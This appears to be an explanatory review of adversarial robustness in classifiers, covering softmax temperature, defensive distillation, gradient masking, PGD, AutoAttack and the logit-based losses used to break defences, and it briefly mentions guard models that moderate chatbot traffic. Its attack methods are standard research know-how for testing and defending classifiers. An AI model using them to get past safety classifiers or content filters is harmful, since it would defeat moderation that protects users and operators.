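# Dropout and softmax output layers in safety-relevant classifiers: their effect on robustness to input perturbations

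## How a classifier produces a label and a confidence, and how its robustness is tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it may label a picture from a car's camera "stop sign" or "speed limit 50", or a photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant". Most classifiers for such tasks are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples. Along with the label, the network gives a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that class.

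More than a decade ago, researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make an accurate network return the wrong label. Engineers have since hoped that two very common components might offer a simple remedy. The softmax layer, at the end of the network, turns its final scores into probabilities. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units. Engineers have credited both with making classifiers more stable, or with making their confidence better match their accuracy.

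A classifier's robustness matters most where someone acts on its answer. Driving systems use classifiers to read traffic signs, hospitals use them to sort medical images, and online services use them to moderate content. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies guard models, which are classifiers that check what a user writes to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies, so that the service can block either one.

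### From an input to a label and a confidence

CIFAR-10, the usual dataset for testing robustness, contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. The early layers turn these into features, which are intermediate numbers that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called a logit, which is a raw score that can be positive or negative. The class with the largest logit becomes the label, and the difference between the largest and second-largest logits is the logit gap.

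The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and T is the temperature, which is one by default. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The largest resulting probability is the confidence.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), so the confidence depends only on the logit gap and the temperature. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88% at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2, and 98% at temperature 0.5. The label is the same in all three cases because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest.

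Guard models compute their confidence in nearly the same way. A language model produces a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues apply the softmax only to the logits of the answer tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

Robustness therefore depends on whether a small change to the input changes the label and whether it changes the confidence. Suppose the gap between the two classes' scores starts at 2. An attack that narrows it to 0.1 keeps the label the same but lowers the confidence from 88% to 52%. An attack that puts the other class ahead by 2 changes the label but leaves the confidence at 88%, so the change can't be detected from the confidence. A car that brakes for whatever sign the network names depends on the label, while a hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a radiologist depends on the confidence as well.

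The softmax adds little sensitivity at temperature one. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove that the softmax's constant is exactly one half, correcting earlier papers that gave it as one. The probabilities can therefore change at most half as much as the logits, so if a faint change to an image changes the probabilities greatly, the layers before the softmax have amplified it.

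### What dropout does, and when

The training algorithm runs the network on labelled examples and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

On every pass, dropout sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero with a fixed probability, often one half, and scales up the remaining units to compensate. At a rate of one half, a unit with the value 3 becomes either 0 or 6, so its average is still 3. Because any unit may be missing, the network has to spread its evidence over many of them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls dropout a standard generalisation technique, meaning one that narrows the gap between accuracy on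 the training data and accuracy on new data.

At prediction time the dropping normally stops. Every unit is active and the same input gives the same logits each time, so an attacker faces no randomness at all. If ordinary dropout affects robustness, it must do so through the weights it leaves behind. (Monte Carlo dropout keeps the dropping on at prediction and averages many passes; it raises separate problems.)

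### Random corruption and deliberate perturbation

Fog, blur and sensor noise corrupt images in ways that do not depend on the network classifying them. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for a particular network and input in order to cause an error. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests the two separately, using CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 dataset, for random corruption and a set of attacks for adversarial perturbation.

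Random noise and adversarial perturbations need separate tests because they can affect a classifier very differently, even when they change each pixel by the same amount. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If every value moves up or down at random by the same small amount, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by about 55 (the square root of 3,072) times the effect of a single pixel. If an adversary matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the score changes by 3,072 times the effect of a single pixel. Real networks are not linear, but the same gap explains why a classifier can withstand random noise and still misclassify an input under an attack of the same size.

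"Size" needs a definition, and the perturbation budget supplies it. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. The two usual measures are

- the l-infinity norm, the largest single change: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε
- the l2 norm, ordinary straight-line distance: √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the standard l-infinity budget is 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 values may change by up to about 3% of the range, and all of them may change at once. The standard l2 budget is 0.5, which would allow one value to change by half the range if no others changed. A perturbation that uses the full l-infinity budget in every value has an l2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the standard l2 budget. Networks generally score better under the l2 budget.

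These budgets are small compared with the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, roughly seven times the budget. They also proved that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both fully accurate and robust to every perturbation of size up to r. Their classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. A member of a class starts at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can become closer than its own. The proof does not show how to train such a network, but it suggests that real networks fail because of their training and architecture, not because the classes overlap.

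### How an attack searches

Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the input, uphill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, spending the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label y. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

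δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L))

where α is the step size and "proj" pulls any value that has overshot back to the limit. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Because the loss surface curves, PGD finds errors that FGSM steps straight over.

Both are white-box attacks, which means the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. They can query the network repeatedly and keep the input changes that help, or build the perturbation on their own network and hope it transfers to the target.

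Robust accuracy is the share of test images that keep the correct label under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice an image counts as robust if the available attacks fail on it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better, untried attack may exist (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

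Accuracy under a single attack can be a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports two accuracies for the same training method at a perturbation size of 8/255: 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps, and 42.43% under AutoAttack, the ensemble that RobustBench uses. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks, which are listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that changes square patches at random.

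### When attacks fail for the wrong reason

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial input exists within the budget, or because the gradient does not point towards one that does exist. The second case is called gradient masking. It can happen when a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, when it adds noise that obscures the gradient, or when very large logits flatten the loss until the computed gradient is practically zero. The adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them with another search method.

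One symptom of gradient masking is a black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a check of this kind on its own models. Running FAB and Square Attack after the two PGD variants broke no further images, as expected without masking.

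The stronger test is an adaptive attack, designed around the particular defence. If an operation has no usable gradient, the attacker computes one from a smooth approximation of the operation. If the network is random at prediction time, the attacker targets the average prediction over many passes. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the accepted way to attack a stochastic classifier. AutoAttack in its default form is not always enough for such tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which itself proposes a method for cleaning images before classification, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences that clean the input with diffusion models (a type of image generator), because the gradients of these defences are obscured.

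For each model, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the best known robust accuracy after any adapted attack. The two figures agree for most models but can differ widely, as they do for the k-Winners-Take-All network, which sets all but the most active units in a layer to zero, and Stable Neural ODE, a network built around a differential equation. For MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to an already trained network, the second figure is about two points lower.

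| CIFAR-10, l-infinity budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

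The network in the first row classifies almost 95% of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy falls to zero under attack.

### Adversarial training and the present state of robust accuracy

The networks of Madry and of Bartoldson owe their scores to adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, PGD first finds perturbations that raise the loss, and the procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images:

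min over weights of the average, over the training data, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Feng and colleagues observe that, at the standard perturbation budgets, only results from adversarial training have held up over time. A claim that dropout or the softmax protects a network without adversarial training therefore needs strong evidence, because attacks have been breaking other defences for nearly a decade.

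Adversarial training needs a strong inner search for perturbations. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports networks trained only on single-step FGSM examples at a budget of 12/255. Their accuracy was 80.23% on clean images but 0.00% under AutoAttack, because they had overfitted to FGSM and did not resist a multi-step attack. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

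Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked them first in June 2026. They used 300 million synthetic images and a network that is very large for such small pictures. Each training iteration includes a ten-step attack, so it takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their scaling laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, regardless of computing power.

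People may not do much better on these images. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the others right, average human accuracy is about 90%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or added a convincing different one. Three raters, all from the team, are a small sample, but the finding suggests that 100% accuracy is the wrong standard for a budget of 8/255, even if the original photographs are far apart.

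Some randomised defences have reported scores above the leaderboard's best. *DIGN* (2026), which uses noise to strengthen networks that are already robust, reports 76.11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 29 points above a network of the same width trained with a standard adversarial method. Such a large gain from what the paper calls a lightweight adaptation especially needs testing with an adaptive attack. The score is comparable with those on the leaderboard only if the perturbation budget is the same and the attack averages over the noise.

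Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's models with undefended networks of the same or similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 17.5 points. (Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, on the strength of its uncorrected AutoAttack score.)

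### Whether the confidence deserves belief

Robust accuracy concerns the label only. For the confidence the central notion is calibration: among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

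ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m and N is the total number. An invented example with 100 predictions and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | 10 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 33 to 67% | 30 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 67 to 100% | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 9.0 |

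The expected calibration error (ECE) is 11.5%. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor. Most of the error comes from the highest-confidence bin, where the classifier is overconfident. In the lowest-confidence bin, it is underconfident. The ECE adds up both kinds of error without recording their direction, so the per-bin results are needed to tell them apart.

A low ECE on ordinary data does not guarantee a low ECE on attacked data. If an attack makes every predicted label wrong and the network stays 95% confident, accuracy is zero and the ECE is 95%, whatever it was on ordinary data. A report of good calibration therefore has to state which inputs were tested.

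Adversarial training lowers a network's confidence. Salvatore and colleagues note that standard networks are often at least 95% confident on CIFAR-10 test images, while robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident on the images they classify correctly. A calibrated network with that confidence would be right about two-thirds of the time, but the leading robust networks are right on roughly 90% of clean images, so they are markedly underconfident on clean data. A softmax temperature below one would raise their confidence towards their accuracy without changing any labels.

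## Softmax temperature and the size of the logits

The temperature is the easiest part of a softmax layer to change, because it takes one division and no retraining. Several teams have found that changing it, before or after training, makes standard attacks fail on a large share of inputs. But most of those inputs are about as easy to attack as before once the attacker corrects for the size of the logits.

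### Rescaling a trained network changes no labels

Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes which one is largest, so a rescaled network gives every input the same label as the original network does, including any perturbed image an attacker could construct.

Any perturbation that flips one network's label therefore flips the other's, so the two networks have the same true robust accuracy. Rescaling a guard model's logits to get better-calibrated confidence scores does not make its labels harder or easier to flip.

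Changing the temperature can still change measured robust accuracy, because the measurement depends on whether the attack finds a perturbation that causes an error. Most attacks use the loss or the probabilities to guide their search, and the temperature changes both. If a tester rescales a trained network's logits and measured robust accuracy rises, the attack has become weaker and the network is as vulnerable as before.

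Training at a different temperature is a separate case. It produces different weights, so it can change labels and, in principle, robustness.

### How a large logit gap hides the gradient

With two classes the algebra is short. Let g(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p = log(1 + exp(−g/T))

and its gradient with respect to the input is

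∇ₓL = −(1/T) · [1 / (1 + exp(g/T))] · ∇ₓg

The factor ∇ₓg describes how the gap responds to each pixel. It contains everything an attacker needs and does not depend on the softmax. The factor in square brackets is the probability of the wrong class. When g is several times larger than T, this probability is almost exactly exp(−g/T), so the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

The table gives the number that multiplies ∇ₓg, ignoring its sign, for three gaps.

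| Logit gap | Confidence at temperature 1 | Multiplier at temperature 1 | Multiplier at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0049 |
| 50 | above 99.99% | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.0038 |
| 500 | above 99.99% | 7.1 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.000067 |

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything much smaller rounds to zero. At temperature 1, the multiplier rounds to zero when the gap exceeds about 104, so for a gap of 500 the computed gradient is zero at every pixel. Dividing the logits by 100 first reduces that gap to 5, which makes the computed gradient nonzero again.

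Under the l-infinity budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by 10⁻²² gives the same step as multiplying it by 0.1. But a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move. If this is true of every pixel, the attack ends at its starting point, and the tester counts the image as robust.

Rounding damages the gradient well before that. With more than two classes the gradient at temperature 1 is

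∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over its rivals. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 at a gap of about 17. The first term then disappears. The attack still raises the rivals' logits, but it no longer pushes down the logit of the correct class.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classifies 81.3% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein ran seven versions of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with different step sizes and update rules, and every one left its accuracy at 78.94%. Identical results from seven different searches suggest that none of them was making progress. Croce and Hein found that the gradient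 was zero at almost every pixel. When they reran PGD with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, the measured accuracy dropped sharply.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence built on temperature dates from November 2015. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one on its output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for protection:

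1. Train a first network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% "seven" and 40% "one".
3. Train a second network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Put the second network into service at temperature 1.

They used a derivative to show that, for fixed logits, the probabilities become less sensitive to the input as the temperature rises. They expected training at a high temperature to build this low sensitivity into the weights, where it would remain after the temperature returned to 1. They added that the idea still needed formal analysis.

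Distillation appeared to make networks much more robust to adversarial inputs. Their attack changed up to 112 input values in an image to make the network output a chosen wrong label. It succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and in 0.45% on a network distilled at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset.

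Papernot and colleagues measured the average gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at temperature 100. They took this as evidence of a smoother network, but they were computing in 32-bit precision, where numbers that small are close to becoming zero, so the result also pointed to a numerical problem.

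The defence lasted about eight months before Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that a network trained at temperature 100 is optimised to make z/100 large, so it learns logits about 100 times larger. The sum of the absolute values of an image's ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, these large logits make the softmax's gradient vanish.

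Carlini and Wagner's main correction was to divide the logits by 100 while computing the attack. With this and two smaller changes, the attack made a distilled network misclassify 96.4% of MNIST images as a chosen wrong class, altering 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed to alter 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but these figures give no evidence that distillation helped.

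A month later they published a more general attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It searches for the smallest perturbation δ that brings a chosen target class t to the top, and measures progress on the logits themselves:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , 0 )

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. Because the formula contains no softmax, large logits cannot shrink its gradient to near zero. The attack and its versions for two other norms succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tried against networks distilled at temperature 100.

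Distillation made the perturbations somewhat larger. On CIFAR-10, the average l-infinity perturbation grew from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still within today's standard budget of 0.031. The training temperature had no visible effect. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and distance to the nearest adversarial image was −0.05. Over the same range, the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

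Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial images against an ordinary network, strengthened them until that network predicted the wrong class with high confidence, and fed them to the distilled network. Once the images were strong enough, the distilled network misclassified nearly all of them.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stops FGSM, a one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner found that it still did so after they divided the logits by the temperature, and said they could not explain why. The defence nevertheless fails against stronger attacks, which find the adversarial inputs that FGSM misses. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the original method, and they proposed a variant.

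### Overconfident text classifiers

The same fault appeared years later in language systems, where it can arise by accident. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers of short texts. The usual attacks on text swap words or characters rather than adjust pixels. TextFooler, for example, ranks the words in a text by their influence on the classifier's output and uses the ranking to decide which to replace.

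Their main test case used DeBERTa, a language model, to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled 89% of clean reviews correctly, and 17.8% under TextFooler. They then lowered the trained model's softmax temperature far below one, which pushed its confidence in every answer close to 100%. Accuracy under TextFooler rose to 54.4%, although the model still gave any given text the same label as before.

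To remove the effect, the attacker recalibrates a copy of the model by fitting the temperature that minimizes the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the true labels on some clean examples. They attack this copy and feed the altered texts to the original model. Any text that flips the copy's label also flips the original's, because the two always predict the same label. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.8%.

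The table also includes PWWS, another word-swapping attack, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. DDi is a form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images.

| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes | Average confidence, clean reviews | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Made overconfident by temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
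| The same model, attacker recalibrates | 90.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same model, attacker recalibrates | 90.1% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Raina and colleagues traced the DDi model's unintended overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a training step that rescales the gradient to the same length for every weight update. Training with this step does not slow down as the loss approaches zero, as ordinary training does, which is probably why the logits keep growing. Adding the step to ordinary training produced the same illusion of robustness, with accuracy under TextFooler at 47.2% before recalibration and 18.8% after. When they removed it from the adversarial training methods they tested, recalibration made practically no difference.

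TextFooler and PWWS use changes in the output probabilities rather than gradients, so the vanishing gradient cannot be what stops them. Raina and colleagues describe this signal as noisy. They compared how each attack ranked the words of each review on the ordinary model and on the overconfident one, and found an average correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. Rounding is the likely cause, though they do not test for it. With two classes, confidence rises with the logit gap at any temperature, so in exact arithmetic a change in temperature would not change which word is most influential. But if removing any of ten words leaves the confidence at 1.0000000 after rounding, the ranking among them is arbitrary.

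The illusion also appeared on other data and models. On AGNews, a dataset of news articles on four topics, overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On Rotten Tomatoes, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 17.0% to 53.6% and BERT's from 21.0% to 45.8%.

Extreme underconfidence also disrupts some attacks, and simple recalibration is less effective at undoing this. With the temperature set so high that the model's average confidence in its chosen class was 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%, and recalibration lowered it only to 31.5%. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. Recalibration needs only the model's answers to ordinary texts, whereas the search takes many more queries, which the operator of an online service might notice.

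Adversarial reviews that TextFooler made on the ordinary model left the DDi model with 52.5% accuracy, not far below the inflated 56.5%. A tester who relied on transfer to check for gradient masking would have wrongly concluded that the robustness was largely real.

### Training image classifiers at a high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, varied the softmax temperature without using distillation. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested every version at temperature 1. They attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), both within the usual budget of 8/255. Some of the CIFAR-10 results follow.

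| Training temperature | Clean | Randomly corrupted | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 72.53% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 73.94% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 74.93% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 73.08% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At temperature 100, PGD made the network misclassify fewer than 1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. By this measure, changing one number in ordinary training would have made the network more robust than both the best network on RobustBench (about 74%) and people (about 90%).

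The 94% in the PGD column overstates the network's robustness, because C&W reduces its accuracy to 37%. Even 37% is probably far too high. On the network trained at temperature 1, C&W failed on 19% of images although PGD succeeded on all of them, so this version of C&W misses many images that are easy to attack. Xuan and colleagues also state that their high-temperature networks are not robust to targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for one particular wrong class.

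The paper explains the PGD result using the distance between each image's features and the last layer's weight vectors, one per class. After high-temperature training, the measured distances to all the wrong classes were about equal. With ordinary training, an image of a cat might lie close to "dog", and an untargeted attack would move it that way. The paper argues that when no wrong class is closest, the gradient is weak and points towards all nine at once. A targeted attack avoids this problem by picking one class.

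They also rejected the objection that the gradient might have vanished. They used the temperature only in training and ran the attacks at temperature 1, so they thought nothing had weakened the gradients.

The history of distillation suggests the opposite. Papernot and colleagues trained at temperature 100 and tested at temperature 1, which made their logits about 100 times too large. Attacking at temperature 1 causes the problem, and attacking at the training temperature would remove it. Xuan and colleagues do not report an attack at the training temperature, so the case against their explanation rests on inference.

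- **The size of the jump.** Suppose a network is 99.9% confident at its training temperature. In the two-class formula that means a scaled gap of about 7. Tested at temperature 1, the gap is about 70 after training at temperature 10, and about 210 after training at temperature 30. The gradient becomes exactly zero at a gap of about 104, between the two. PGD accuracy jumps from 0.56% to 91.09% between the same two temperatures.
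- **The direction of the gradient.** In the formula for several classes, the rivals' coefficients add up to 1 − p_y, which is also the size of the coefficient on the correct class. In exact arithmetic the attack therefore always pushes the correct class down as hard as it pushes all the rivals up, however evenly they share the probability. Only rounding can remove that push.
- **Targeted attacks.** A targeted attack on the cross-entropy minimises −log pₜ for its target class t. With two classes the multiplier on ∇ₓg is then 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which is close to one when the gap is large. The targeted attack has a full-strength gradient exactly where the untargeted one has none. Vulnerability to targeted attacks therefore fits a vanishing gradient just as well as it fits the absence of a closest rival.
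- **Two-class models.** If the protection came from having many equally distant rivals, a classifier with a single rival should show none. The overconfident film-review classifier has one rival and showed a threefold illusion. The attacks on it were of a different type, so this is weaker evidence than the rest.

The even spacing of the classes is a poor explanation for a PGD accuracy of 94%. The spacing itself may well be real, since Xuan and colleagues measured it across the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

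### Whether any of the gain is real

Dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing the last-layer weights by T, so training at temperature T is equivalent to ordinary training of a network whose last-layer weights start T times smaller and change at a different rate. A high training temperature can therefore improve robustness only by changing the course of training. Xuan and colleagues note two such changes, smaller gradient steps and updates that spread more evenly over the wrong classes instead of concentrating on the most likely one.

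Raina and colleagues provide the best evidence of a real effect, because they recalibrated before attacking. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at temperature 200 and compared it with a model trained at temperature 1, using gradient normalisation for both. Under TextFooler, the temperature-200 model scored 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% after, against 18.8% for the comparison model. Recalibration therefore removed about four-fifths of the apparent gain, leaving about 8 points. The remaining gains were 10 points under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Temperature 200 was the best of the six settings they tried for TextFooler, and the result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across training runs.

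On their other datasets the gain was small, absent or negative. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration.

| Task | Trained at temperature 1 | Trained at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 5.4% | 9.0% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Emotion in tweets | 6.5% | 7.6% |
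| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 29.5% | 23.5% (at temperature 20, the highest tried) |

On AGNews, temperature 20 lowered the score by six points with the full training set but raised it by six with about a tenth of the data. Raina and colleagues do not explain this difference. A high temperature may mainly prevent overfitting, which matters more when examples are scarce, but it had opposite effects on CoLA and MRPC, which are both small datasets.

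Their own explanation is that high-temperature training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so that an attacker has further to go. Distance between logits cannot be the whole reason. To a first approximation, the smallest l-infinity perturbation that closes a gap is

ε ≈ g / ‖∇ₓg‖₁

where the denominator adds up the sizes of the gap's responses to every pixel. (For text, the word embeddings take the place of pixels.) Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom by 100 and leaves ε alone. Robustness improves only if the gap grows faster than its sensitivity to the input, and Raina and colleagues measured the range of the logits, not this ratio.

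Gradient masking cannot explain the results on corrupted images, since fog and blur are applied without using gradients. Xuan and colleagues found that raising the training temperature from 1 to 30 increased ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 72.5% to 74.9%. On corrupted CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 50.7% at temperature 10. But accuracy on clean images also rose, by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, so most of the improvement probably came from the network training better overall. A vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset did not improve on corrupted CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 92.2% at temperature 1 and 91.6% at temperature 100.

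Xuan and colleagues also tried temperature in adversarial training, in an experiment they call preliminary. They applied it only to the loss on clean images and kept the loss on attacked images at temperature 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 49.2% and reduced clean accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. This gain would be valuable, but it may not be real, because the loss on clean images still rewards very large logits, and these disable PGD on the cross-entropy, the only attack reported for this experiment. Testing with AutoAttack would show how much of the gain remains.

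### Attack losses that ignore the size of the logits

An attacker who knows about the problem can divide the logits by a suitable number. A tester who has to compare fifty defences needs a loss that works without choosing one. The difference between logits, which Carlini and Wagner used, goes most of the way. In untargeted form it is

CW = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y

This loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. On the Atzmon network, seven versions of PGD on the cross-entropy all left accuracy at 78.9%, while the same attacks with this loss lowered accuracy to about 40%.

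The difference still grows and shrinks with the logits, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If an image has logits 500, 450 and 100 and the first class is correct, its DLR is −50/400, or −0.125. Dividing every logit by 100 gives 5, 4.5 and 1, and the DLR is −0.5/4, which is still −0.125. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR unchanged. Neither operation changes the predicted label, so the loss depends only on differences that can affect the decision.

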